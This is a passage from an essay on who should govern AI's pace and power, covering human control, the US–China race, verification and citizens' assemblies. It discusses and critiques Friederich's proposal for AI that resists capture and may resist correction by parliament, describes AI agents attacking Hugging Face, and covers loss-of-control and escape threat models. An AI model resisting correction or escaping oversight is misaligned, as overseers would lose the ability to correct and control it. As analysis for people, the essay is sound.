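One objection to valuing human control for its own sake is that most people have little control to lose. A single voter among a hundred million almost never changes the result of an election, and nobody chose the century or the economy they live in. Each person's influence is indeed small, but voters are still part of a public that decides, and they can argue with their neighbours about what it should do. They would not have that role under a perfect AI ruler, even if it consulted them.

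It is harder to know whether people value self-direction in itself. They may dislike rule by outsiders because outsiders have usually exploited them. Nobody has ever lived under a ruler who was certain to be good, so people's reactions to imagining one are weak evidence. A utilitarian can also count self-direction as part of welfare. The health ministry would then count it as a benefit of keeping the officials, and AI should still take over if that would save enough additional lives.

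Whatever its source, the value of human control is probably limited. Few people would let a thousand patients die so that officials rather than a program could compare treatments. Many more would accept a loss to have humans decide their country's laws or what children learn. This supports distinguishing governance from tasks like Amodei's, although the distinction is not sharp. Hospital staff may see allocating a kidney as a task, but a patient who is refused one has good reason to see it as governance.

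Some people in the industry think a handover to AI is unavoidable, without claiming that it would be good. Dean Ball of OpenAI calls this the "silent consensus" and says people share it because it seems inevitable, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that he didn't prefer permanent rule by AI but could see no other future once superintelligence existed. Mowshowitz opposes a handover, but thinks every known alternative except not building superintelligence is either worse or unstable. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman accept that staying in control means limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. If so, keeping control would mean giving up some of the benefits that a more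 capable system could have brought.

### Control by whom?

Human control of an AI system usually means control by the people who operate it. Like Bengio, the philosopher Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that highly capable AI would concentrate power in those people if it always obeyed them, so human control of AI could undermine democracy. Many AI researchers nevertheless aim for this obedience, since they often call a system aligned if it tries to do what its operators want.

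Friederich uses Bostrom's distinction between "transition risks" and "state risks" to explain why this danger lasts. AI that pursues goals nobody wanted is mainly a transition risk, which is high when the technology arrives and falls once developers learn to prevent it. Obedient AI is mainly a state risk, which continues for as long as the technology exists, because good operators can become corrupt or be replaced by bad ones. If the chance that someone uses obedient AI to seize permanent power were only 1% a year, the total risk would pass 10% in the eleventh year and reach 63% after a century. Good institutions might reduce the yearly risk, but they would have to keep it low indefinitely.

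He considers the usual safeguards inadequate. Several operators might not keep one another in check as nuclear powers do, because a hostile use of AI, unlike a nuclear explosion, could be gradual and easy to deny. A law could reserve the most powerful systems for elected leaders and limit how they use them, but the systems would still obey a leader who broke the law.

Friederich therefore suggests that liberal democracies, if they allow such AI at all, should make it resist capture by any individual. It would respect human rights and promote people's welfare, but also have some goals of its own and not simply follow orders. He calls this arrangement "symbiotic" because people would accommodate the system's harmless preferences in return for its help. He mainly compares the system to universities, whose norms, such as organised scepticism, help stop powerful people from bending research to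 their own ends. Like an energy network, it could be publicly or privately owned. Its effect on power would resemble that of a constitutional court.

The proposal is also flawed because the AI system might be harder to change than a court. Judges retire, governments appoint new ones, and citizens can amend the constitution, but an AI system that resisted every attempt to take it over might also resist a parliament that had good reason to change it. To accept changes from parliament but refuse them from a dictator, it would have to recognise legitimate authority correctly, even during a coup when both sides claim it. Its designers would also choose its original goals, so for a time they would hold much of the power that Friederich wants to spread.

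Another difficulty is that a very capable system might stop needing people. Humans could offer little in return for its help, so it would keep helping them only as long as doing so served its own goals. Developers would also find it harder to notice a dangerous fault, because some disobedience would be normal in Friederich's system and so would be a less useful warning sign than in a system that should always obey.

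Friederich presents the idea tentatively and acknowledges that every step would be extremely hard. He also says that democracies should slow AI development if AI with unwanted goals is the greater danger, and he later came to think a radical slowdown might be necessary. Part of his disagreement with other researchers is verbal, since someone who defined alignment as respect for human values would call his system aligned. A more modest remedy is AI that refuses some illegal orders but stays open to correction. It would prevent fewer abuses of power than Friederich's proposal, but people could still repair their mistakes.

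### If controlling AI wrongs it

The case for control has so far considered only its effects on people, but control could also harm AI systems if any of them have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that the usual methods of making AI safe would then be likely to wrong those systems.

Bradley and Saad's main example is Emma, an imaginary computer emulation of a human brain that a company builds from scans of thousands of volunteers. As her thinking becomes coherent, she plausibly has sensations, emotions and conscious thoughts. To satisfy safety rules, the company secretly places her in virtual situations to see how she behaves. It also confines her, monitors her and changes her goals. Doing these things to an innocent human would be a serious wrong. Bradley and Saad argue that similar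 problems could arise for successors of today's language models, and that a company could copy such systems in huge numbers soon after creating them.

They think a system deserves moral consideration if the evidence gives a non-negligible probability that it has interests, even without proof that it is conscious. They conclude that developers should delay such systems until they have resolved the ethical problems. They neither recommend building AI without alignment nor claim that ethical alignment is impossible.

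If AI systems had moral status, controlling them would be harder to justify, but not always wrong. People have moral status, yet a state may quarantine someone who carries a deadly infection if it treats them decently and confines them no longer than necessary. Moral status also would not give AI a right to rule, because having interests that count is different from having authority over others. But it would complicate self-government. If AI systems became citizens with an equal say, a company that could make a million copies of one might be able to outvote a city.

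Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, thinks this line of argument is dangerous. In his 2025 essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, he wrote that there was no evidence that existing AI was conscious. He feared that developers would soon build systems that merely seemed conscious, and that people who believed the illusion would campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. He wants companies to avoid giving that impression and to focus on the welfare of humans and other beings already known to have interests.

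Suleyman is right that a model's statements about its feelings prove little, because the model has learned from the writing of people who have feelings. This applies equally to statements that it has none. His point about existing systems also does little to weaken Bradley and Saad's argument, which concerns what companies may build next. Both sides would prefer developers not to create machines with a serious claim to moral status, but they disagree about how much weight to give the possibility that this happens anyway.

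The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, has proposed "neutralizing" AI systems so that nobody would have grounds to claim rights for them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, objects that this would make the systems less capable and harder to align, and would create an adversarial relationship with them. He would prefer that developers who don't want AI with a claim to rights consider not building it. Bradley and Saad agree that not building such AI is the most obvious solution, but they think it may be unrealistic and that the chance to choose it may not last.

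## Must democracies advance AI quickly to protect themselves?

A democracy might slow AI down for any of the reasons above, but it can't make other countries do the same. Many people argue that democracies have to build advanced AI quickly, because an autocracy that built it first could dominate them. After the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025, Anthropic wrote that "we must ensure democratic societies lead in AI" and that authoritarian countries must not use it to establish global military dominance.

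The argument has three premises:

- Advanced AI will give whoever leads in it decisive power over other countries.
- An autocracy, most likely China, may get that power first.
- An autocracy with that power would end democracy in other countries, or at least endanger it.

If all of this is true, democracies must lead in AI, and moving quickly would help protect democratic values rather than conflict with them. Someone who didn't care about cures or economic growth could still want AI to advance quickly for this reason. A parliament that spent six months debating a new model might be putting its own future at risk.

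Even some people who want to slow AI development accept much of this argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly, but warned that not building the technology at all "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) quotes him as saying that any slowdown must be "limited by the lead" that American companies have. A nine-month lead, for example, would allow a slowdown of at most nine months. Amodei thinks a longer slowdown would let Chinese projects dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

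President Trump rejected a slowdown altogether, on the grounds that "whoever wins AI, wins" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). This version of the argument doesn't mention democracy, so it would give China's leaders an equally good reason to race.

The argument also serves AI companies' interests. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes Mark Zuckerberg warning the US Senate in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. But the argument could still be sound, so it matters more whether its premises are true.

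### How good are the premises?

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, disputes the premise that AI will confer decisive power. He asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, and why factories, energy, engineers and alliances would stop mattering. For a lead to be decisive, AI would have to improve military power very suddenly, since rivals could keep up with gradual gains. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence. However good its AI was, the United States could not dominate a country that could still destroy American cities in retaliation.

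No existing system comes close to meeting the second condition. But AI can be dangerous in the wrong hands without being decisive, because better drones and cyberweapons could win a war without threatening anyone's nuclear weapons. Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, and that democracies need enough strength to deter aggression. These are reasons to keep up with China, which is less demanding than being first.

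There is more evidence about whether an autocracy is likely to develop advanced AI first. In written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Kyle Chan reported that China's best models were several months or more behind America's, partly because export controls and a shortage of money limited Chinese companies' access to computing power. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that America's lead in computing power will last through 2027, even if China pools nearly all its chips and the United States barely pools any.

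In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a report for Forethought, Parrack (2026) accepts that the United States should stay ahead of China but concludes that it doesn't need to hurry, because by Parrack's estimate it has about nine times as much computing power for AI. Suppose China has one unit and uses half of it for research. A single American project could match that research with half a unit, leaving 8.5 units for running AI in the economy and the military, 17 times China's remaining 0.5. Even if four American companies each spent half a unit on research, the ratio would be 14.

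Parrack's estimate depends on export controls continuing to work and on American companies protecting their models. If Chinese spies copy a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), China can catch up immediately without building its own. Racing doesn't prevent such theft, and Parrack thinks slower research would give companies time to improve their security.

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* disputes the remaining premise, arguing that a government can oppress its own people without threatening anyone abroad. Amodei concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression in China. This is a fair objection to treating every autocracy as an aggressor. But if AI gave China decisive power, other countries would depend on its goodwill whatever it intended. Most countries would be equally dependent on the United States if it won the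 race, which is a problem for the race's supporters.

### The Manhattan Trap

Some proposals call for an American project to build superintelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and mainly want to survive. They argue that a race to build it would then be extremely dangerous, so the assumptions that seem to make the race necessary also make it self-defeating.

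The race could first of all cause a war. If American superintelligence might soon disable China's nuclear weapons, China would have reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. It might use cyberattacks or a limited strike, hoping that neither would lead to nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid this danger only under one of three conditions:

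- China doesn't realise what superintelligence could do. But then America has no Chinese project to race against.
- China doesn't know how close America is. But an enormous project is hard to hide, and Soviet spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project.
- China thinks it has a good chance of winning. But then the race is so close that neither side can spare time for safety.

According to this objection, even if democracies must lead in AI, it doesn't follow that they should race, because trying to get ahead could provoke the attack that the lead was meant to prevent. The objection is less certain than it sounds, because China would also fear American retaliation and might prefer to steal the models. Theft would avoid a war, but America would still lose its lead.

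Racing also makes it harder to keep control of AI systems. One country could get decisively ahead only if its AI improved very rapidly, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. Katzke and Futerman point out that a system able to defeat any army could also defeat the army of the country that built it, though they don't estimate how likely a loss of control is. This is a reason to doubt an unstated assumption in the argument for racing, that a democracy that builds the technology first will be the one using it.

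The case for racing also tacitly assumes that a democracy which wins will remain a democracy. The people who controlled an American superintelligence could defy Congress as well as China, and a hurried, secret project would give the public no say in how they used it. Amodei recognises part of this danger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as naming AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. Supporters of the race can reply that American courts and voters would have some chance of restraining an American project but none of restraining a Chinese one. That reply is good only if the American project develops slowly and openly enough for courts and voters to act.

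Katzke and Futerman grant that a rational government might still race. Suppose the United States would have a 90% chance of keeping control of a superintelligence it built, and that if it does not build one, there is a 20% chance that China will. Suppose it also considers being at China's mercy as bad as losing control of AI. Building superintelligence then carries a 10% risk of disaster, compared with 20% for holding back, so the government builds it.

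However, this calculation omits the other two dangers. If the project also had a 10% chance of provoking a disastrous war and a 10% chance of ending democracy at home, the chance of avoiding all three disasters would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. Building would then carry a 27% risk, and holding back would be safer. These figures are illustrative, but they show that a government could favour racing simply because it had counted only one of the three dangers.

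Anyone who cares about humanity as a whole has a further reason to hold back, since submission to a foreign power is less bad than extinction. The physicist Arthur Compton took an extreme form of this view when discussing whether an atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Katzke and Futerman don't rely on this argument because they want to persuade governments that care mainly about their own survival.

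Katzke and Futerman's argument is weaker if AI gives a large but not decisive advantage. China would then have less reason to attack, and a runaway system would be less dangerous. Democracies would still want good military AI, and Katzke and Futerman don't object to that. They distinguish a general lead in technology, which most American politicians already favour, from a race to superintelligence.

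### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Even a government that would prefer both sides to hold back may feel forced to race. Game theorists often describe such situations as a prisoner's dilemma. In the table below, the first number in each pair shows how good the outcome is for the United States, and the second how good it is for China.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
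| US holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| US races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 12 by racing and 10 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So the United States does better by racing, whatever China does. China is in the same position, so both race and each gets 1, although each would have gotten 10 if both had held back.

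In a stag hunt, by contrast, each side prefers to hold back if it is sure the other will. The name comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. Katzke and Futerman call this game a trust dilemma and illustrate it with these numbers:

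| Stag hunt | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Only the payoff for racing alone changes, from 12 to 2, because the winner might lose control of its own AI or provoke a war. The United States now does better by holding back if China does, but it should still race if China races. Both sides could therefore settle on restraint or on racing, depending on what each expects the other to do.

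In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue that the AI race is a stag hunt, in which a company or country that trusted its rivals would rather slow down with them than gain a temporary lead that might ruin everyone. They describe one race between companies inside another between governments, and think neither requires a world government to stop it. American companies and officials resist binding rules mainly by saying that China would win, so ending the race between governments would also remove the companies' best excuse.

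Amodei has described the rivalry in terms closer to the prisoner's dilemma. He told ChinaTalk that if the United States and China were evenly matched, AI's great economic and military value would make it sensible for both to keep pushing ahead, unless there were very strong evidence of danger. Such evidence would make racing alone less attractive and could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, so the two views partly agree.

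Political leaders act on the danger as they see it, and they may see it differently from researchers. In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down, one of which was an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. Trump also heard about such incidents, but he blamed "negative forces" for stirring up fears. A president who thinks the danger is imaginary will value winning alone at 12, even if its true value is 2.

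### What verification would have to provide

Two governments in a stag hunt need enough evidence to trust each other. Let *p* be the probability that the other side holds back, and *T* the value of racing alone. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth *Tp* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is therefore better when

*p* > 1 / (11 − *T*)

If *T* is 2, as in Katzke and Futerman's example, each side needs to be only 11% confident that the other will cooperate. This supports their claim that verification could be far from perfect. But the required confidence rises to 50% if *T* is 9, and no amount is enough if *T* is 10 or more. A large enough advantage from cheating therefore turns the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

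Inspections could still prevent cheating if they exposed it early enough for the other side to start racing too. The cheater would then get 1 instead of the full value of winning alone. If winning alone is worth 12, cheating stops being worthwhile once inspectors have more than an 18% chance of catching it in time. If winning alone is worth 100, they need more than a 91% chance. The more decisive people believe AI will be, the better the inspections have to be, unless people also believe that winning alone would be dangerous. Faster AI progress also makes the inspectors' job harder, because the other side has less time to respond after a secret project is discovered.

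Katzke and Futerman are fairly optimistic about detecting a secret superintelligence project. It would need huge data centres that satellites could see, and auditors, whistleblowers and monitoring built into chips could add further evidence. They draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control often fails because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance also reveal military secrets. Inspections work best when a weapon is easy to distinguish from civilian technology and isn't already in use throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman expect superintelligence to meet both conditions, though they don't expect AI in general to.

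This may be too hopeful, because satellite images can reveal a data centre but not whether its chips are being used to train a more powerful model or to answer customers' questions. Inspectors would need to tell these uses apart in the kind of slowdown Parrack has in mind, in which companies limit research but keep selling AI. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that inspections would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or use far fewer chips.

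Landemore and Tang add that the inspectors must be credible to every side. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, which would help show whether they are keeping their commitments. But Chinese officials have little reason to trust evaluators who work at the invitation of American companies and apply limits those companies set. Americans would presumably distrust Chinese evaluators for the same reason. Landemore and Tang want a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, to help set the pace of AI development.

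### How China and outside analysts responded

China's government called the September proposals for a slowdown "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interests. In his essay, Amodei had proposed slowing down but also warned that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. China's response is therefore weak evidence that it would reject a slowdown agreement that treated both countries equally.

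Shultz also accuses Amodei of stoking a cold war over AI with China, the country whose cooperation the United States most needs. He says Amodei implies, without evidence, that people in China don't worry about losing control of AI. Shultz grants that China uses AI for censorship and surveillance, but says it is the United States that now relies on AI for military dominance. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) takes the opposite view and sides with Trump. John Strand, who owns a computer security company, told TechRadar that limits adopted by a single company or country would be hard to sustain until the United States, China and the main AI companies were all taking part in the same talks.

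During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported that Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. In November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had started, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

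These arrangements don't limit either country's AI, and an incident channel can't show whether the other side is holding back. But they could make a stag hunt more likely. If each government told the other when its systems escaped control, both would have better evidence that winning alone is dangerous. Amodei welcomed the channel in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), although he still wanted strict export controls on China and wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

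### Who a coalition of democracies leaves out

If democracies must lead in AI, they could do so jointly. In June 2026, Amodei proposed that they coordinate their rules, share advanced chips with trusted partners and restrict their adversaries' access. Ryan (2026) objects in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that this would exclude much of the world from decisions about dangers that affect everyone. A virus designed with AI would spread outside the coalition too, and might do the most harm where hospitals are already short of beds. Amodei's proposal includes developing countries only as possible recipients of some of the benefits.

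Ryan disputes that leadership by democracies is enough, but not that AI is powerful or that autocracies are dangerous. A coalition can't easily inspect laboratories in countries that don't belong to it, and people are less likely to follow rules they had no part in making. Excluding other countries from making the rules also weakens the democracies' claim to authority, which rests on the principle that those subject to power should have a say in it.

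Ryan prefers an approach closer to nuclear arms control, in which the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections cover rivals as well as allies. He admits the record is mixed. Negotiators spent a decade on a system for verifying the ban on biological weapons, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. Ryan takes this history as a reason to start early on AI.

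Democracies could probably form a coalition sooner than the whole world could agree on a treaty, and its members could limit their own companies while they negotiated with China. But the coalition would also restrict China's access to chips. If China saw this as an attempt to gain decisive power over it, it would have more reason to race and less reason to let the coalition's inspectors in.

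## Who may decide how fast AI advances?

Whether a democracy races China or seeks an agreement with it, somebody has to decide how fast AI advances. Companies, elected governments, courts and assemblies of ordinary citizens all have some claim to make that decision. In the autumn of 2026, leading AI companies and the US president took opposing positions on the pace, and a group of nonprofits asked a judge to intervene.

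### The dispute of autumn 2026

The pressure to slow down began inside the industry. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. On 12 September, Amodei published his own call for a slower pace. Landemore and Tang report that Altman agreed within hours. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right," and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the idea. But Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis did not help work out the details.

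President Trump refused because he wanted to keep America's lead over China. Former president Barack Obama wanted the public involved in the decisions, and Kamala Harris, Trump's 2024 opponent, called for federal oversight and international agreements, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026). The Democrats, who had stressed the need to regulate AI, won back control of Congress in November.

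On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, asking a San Francisco court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

An elected government can favour speed as well as restraint. Trump used his elected office to keep AI advancing, while the executives who asked for restraint were unelected. A company may slow its own work without anyone's permission. But if the companies had jointly imposed a slowdown on the whole industry against the president's wishes, they would have overruled an elected government, even if the slowdown had made the world safer.

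People vote for a president for many reasons and can't cast a separate vote on AI, so Trump's election doesn't prove that voters wanted it to advance quickly. The new Congress has as good a democratic claim to decide the pace as he does, and it could pass a law to slow AI down.

### What Americans told pollsters

Hendrix collected five national polls from 2026, in which 55% to 77% of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop.

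| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Too fast, or slow down or stop | Democrats / Republicans / independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January, 1,005 registered voters (±3 points) | Is the use of AI in the US moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% | 64% / 54% / 60% |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults (±2.5) | What should US AI companies do about the speed of research and development? | 55% (12% stop, 43% slow down) | 68% / 41% / 58% |
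| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September, 1,202 adults (±3.5) | Should US companies stop or slow powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, keep the current pace, or go faster? | 77% (30% stop, 47% slow down) | Not published |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults (±2.9) | Is AI in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% | 76% / 54% / not reported separately |
| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October, 1,381 registered voters (±3.4) | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% | 82% / 59% / 74% |

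The wording of poll questions matters a great deal. In polls about a week apart, CBS and Quinnipiac both asked what American companies should do, and their results differ by 22 points, far more than sampling error would explain. Quinnipiac's options were that companies should stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", which gives people a reason for the delay and a point at which it would end, while the CBS question included neither.

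Republicans' answers also depended on the question. In three polls, 54% to 59% of them thought AI was moving too fast, but only 41% told CBS that companies should slow down or stop. Some Republicans may dislike the pace but still not want American companies to hold back, perhaps because they share Trump's worry about China. The polls can't confirm this because none of the questions mentioned China. The questions also didn't mention cures that a slowdown might delay.

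Such poll answers can't authorize a particular policy. In *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, Frazier (2026) observes that polls give only broad indicators and leave open what kind of regulation people want and who should impose it. Someone who says AI is advancing too quickly might want a six-month inspection of new models, a ban on superintelligence or fewer chatbots in schools, so a parliament that ordered the inspection couldn't claim that 71% of people had voted for it.

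The polls show no public mandate for advancing AI faster. Only 1% to 8% of respondents thought AI was advancing too slowly or wanted companies to speed up, though 14% to 37% were content with the current pace. That gives legislators a good reason to take up the question and to ask voters about specific policies and their drawbacks.

### The complaint that nobody voted for this

Companies currently make most of the decisions about how fast AI advances. They know their systems better than anyone else, can act within days, and own what they build, but they also profit from their decisions.

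In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincerely worried but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Amodei compared the outside evaluators Anthropic has promised to admit to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf answers that banks tolerate supervisors only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also expects evaluators to eventually apply for jobs at the companies they monitor, because the companies pay far more. He draws a comparison with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

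This is a strong argument against relying on voluntary evaluation alone, but evaluators can still be useful without legal powers. METR publicly expressed doubts about Anthropic's July models, which a captured auditor would be unlikely to do, although Anthropic decided how much of the evidence METR could publish.

Other critics object to the decision to build the technology at all. In *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, Lazar and Pascal (2024) argue that a democracy needs to give AGI a "greenlight" before anyone builds it, and that rules to make it safer are not enough. They cite human cloning as a technology that societies chose to hold back. They also distinguish democratic input from democratic control, because a company that invites input still decides which questions to ask. In 2023, for example, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans what principles its model should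 follow. Lovely calls such exercises little more than "market research", since they never ask whether the technology should exist.

Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* recalls that Altman told The New Yorker in 2016 that OpenAI was planning to let large parts of the world elect representatives to a new governance board. OpenAI never did so. The article concludes that the public would probably end the whole project if it could vote, and Lovely likewise thinks nobody would vote for AGI. The polls don't support such a confident claim. Most Americans want AI to slow down, but only 12% told CBS that companies should stop developing it. (None of the polls asked about AGI in particular, which might be less popular.)

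An obvious reply is that societies don't normally vote on inventions, and didn't vote on the printing press, the car or the web. If inventors had needed majority approval, voters would have had to judge these inventions before anyone knew what they were good for, and the people whose trades they threatened would have campaigned against them. Defenders of AI companies can add that hundreds of millions of people have chosen to use chatbots.

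That reply is right about most inventions, but choosing to use a chatbot isn't the same as agreeing to whatever the company builds next. Governments also require permission in advance for some technologies, such as new drugs and nuclear reactors, even when a company already has customers for them. Citizens elect the legislators who decide what needs a licence and set up an agency to grant it. Democratic control of frontier AI could work the same way, without a referendum on every model.

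### When does a private choice become a public matter?

The American philosopher John Dewey argued in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) that a transaction between two people is private as long as its consequences fall mainly on them. It becomes public when it affects others so seriously that they need some way to control the consequences.

By this standard, much of AI progress can remain a private decision. If a company sells a poor chatbot, most of the people it harms can stop using it. A hospital that adopts a better diagnostic program mainly affects its own patients and staff, and existing medical law covers them. But a model that can break into computers endangers people who have never used it, as happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. People also cannot escape the risk of extinction by refusing to use AI, and if extinction happened, nobody could reverse the decision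 that led to it.

The boundary between private and public decisions therefore moves as AI becomes more capable. Training a model was almost entirely a private matter in 2019, but it becomes a public one when the model might escape its developers' control, even if the company never sells it.

### Elected governments and courts

Elected governments usually decide public matters. They can compel companies to obey, and voters who dislike the results can replace them. But Open Magazine points out that ambition for national leadership can push governments towards faster development, just as profit pushes companies. Legislatures are also slow, and officials often depend on AI companies for technical information.

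Courts can step in when a government doesn't act. A judge must address a complaint that meets the legal requirements, and can compel companies to produce evidence and issue orders that bind them. The nonprofits' November lawsuit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices they call unlawful include developing superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. The nonprofits quote the executives' own warnings as evidence of the danger. No court had ruled on the case by mid-November.

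A court's authority comes from the law it applies. If a company has broken a safety law, a judge who stops it is carrying out what elected legislators decided. The lawsuit asks a judge to halt frontier AI under California's ban on unfair business practices, but the legislators who passed that ban probably didn't have superintelligence in mind. A judge who agreed would be making a large political choice on behalf of people who had never debated it. Legislators could still override the ruling by changing the law, but this would take time.

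Courts are also poorly placed to set the pace of AI. A judge can forbid or allow a practice, but would find it hard to decide that AI should advance at half its present speed and to adjust that figure every few months. An order would cover only the companies in the case, so their competitors could carry on. Courts are better suited to enforcing limits set by others and to protecting individuals from unfair treatment under those limits.

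### Everyone affected should have a say

The risks of frontier AI extend to everyone, but only San Francisco's voters elect the judges of the city's superior court, and only American voters elect Congress. If Congress approved a launch with a 10% risk of extinction, the about 96% of the world's people who live outside the United States would face the same risk as Americans without having had a vote.

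Many democratic theorists hold that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Robert Dahl called this the "principle of affected interests" in *After the Revolution?* (1970). The principle explains why a town shouldn't be free to dump its sewage in a river that another town drinks from, and why a few companies shouldn't set the pace of AI alone.

The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is difficult to apply literally. The philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that who is affected depends on what people decide, so nobody can list the voters beforehand. To be safe, organisers would have to include everyone who might be affected, and almost every vote would become a world vote. This looks absurd for a school budget but much less so for launching a superintelligence, if the launch might kill everyone. But there is no world electorate,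 and many governments don't let even their own citizens vote freely.

Some theorists would give a vote only to people whom a decision coerces, normally those who live under the law. That would leave foreigners without a vote on American AI policy. But if Lazar is right that AI systems govern their users by limiting what those users can do, a user in Nairobi has a claim against an American company even on this narrower view.

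Under a modest version of the principle, affected people must have some say, such as a hearing or a representative, but not necessarily an equal vote. Governments could adopt this version now, for instance by letting other countries submit evidence before approving a dangerous model.

Future people can't even take part in a hearing. A trustee could speak for them, as the Future Generations Commissioner does in Wales, but it is unclear how much weight the trustee's views should have. If every person who might ever live counted as one voter, the trustee would outvote all living people on every question. The trustee would also have to guess what future people will want, and might substitute their own ideas about what makes a good future.

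### Who judges extreme risks?

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that the founding works of existential risk studies rely on three uncommon beliefs: that humans should develop into more capable beings, that the best future contains as much total welfare as possible, and that effects on the very distant future matter most. These beliefs shape even the definition of existential risk. If an existential catastrophe includes any permanent failure to reach humanity's full technological potential, then a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology counts as one, as does extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp suspect that most people would find this strange.

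They offer some evidence that such views are rare. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. The main research centres are in or near Oxford, Cambridge and San Francisco, and wealthy donors pay for much of the work.

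Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unpopular view may be correct. But they argue that nobody knows which moral theory is right, and that every theory sometimes supports actions nearly everyone finds wrong. A small group that relies on one theory may therefore make a terrible mistake without noticing, such as recommending dangerous emergency measures because it gives an imagined future too much weight. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study how catastrophes happen separately from which futures are good, and they want a much wider range of people to decide which risks are worth taking.

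More people can share in the decision without everyone's estimate of the risk being treated as equally good. A random group of citizens has no special ability to work out whether a launch carries a 2% or a 10% chance of disaster. But as with the two kidney patients, knowing the odds doesn't settle what to do about them. The best argument for citizens' assemblies is that they let experts estimate the risk and citizens judge what to do about it.

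### A global citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly is a group chosen by lot to resemble the wider population. Its members hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Because they don't run for office, they owe nothing to donors and don't have to worry about re-election.

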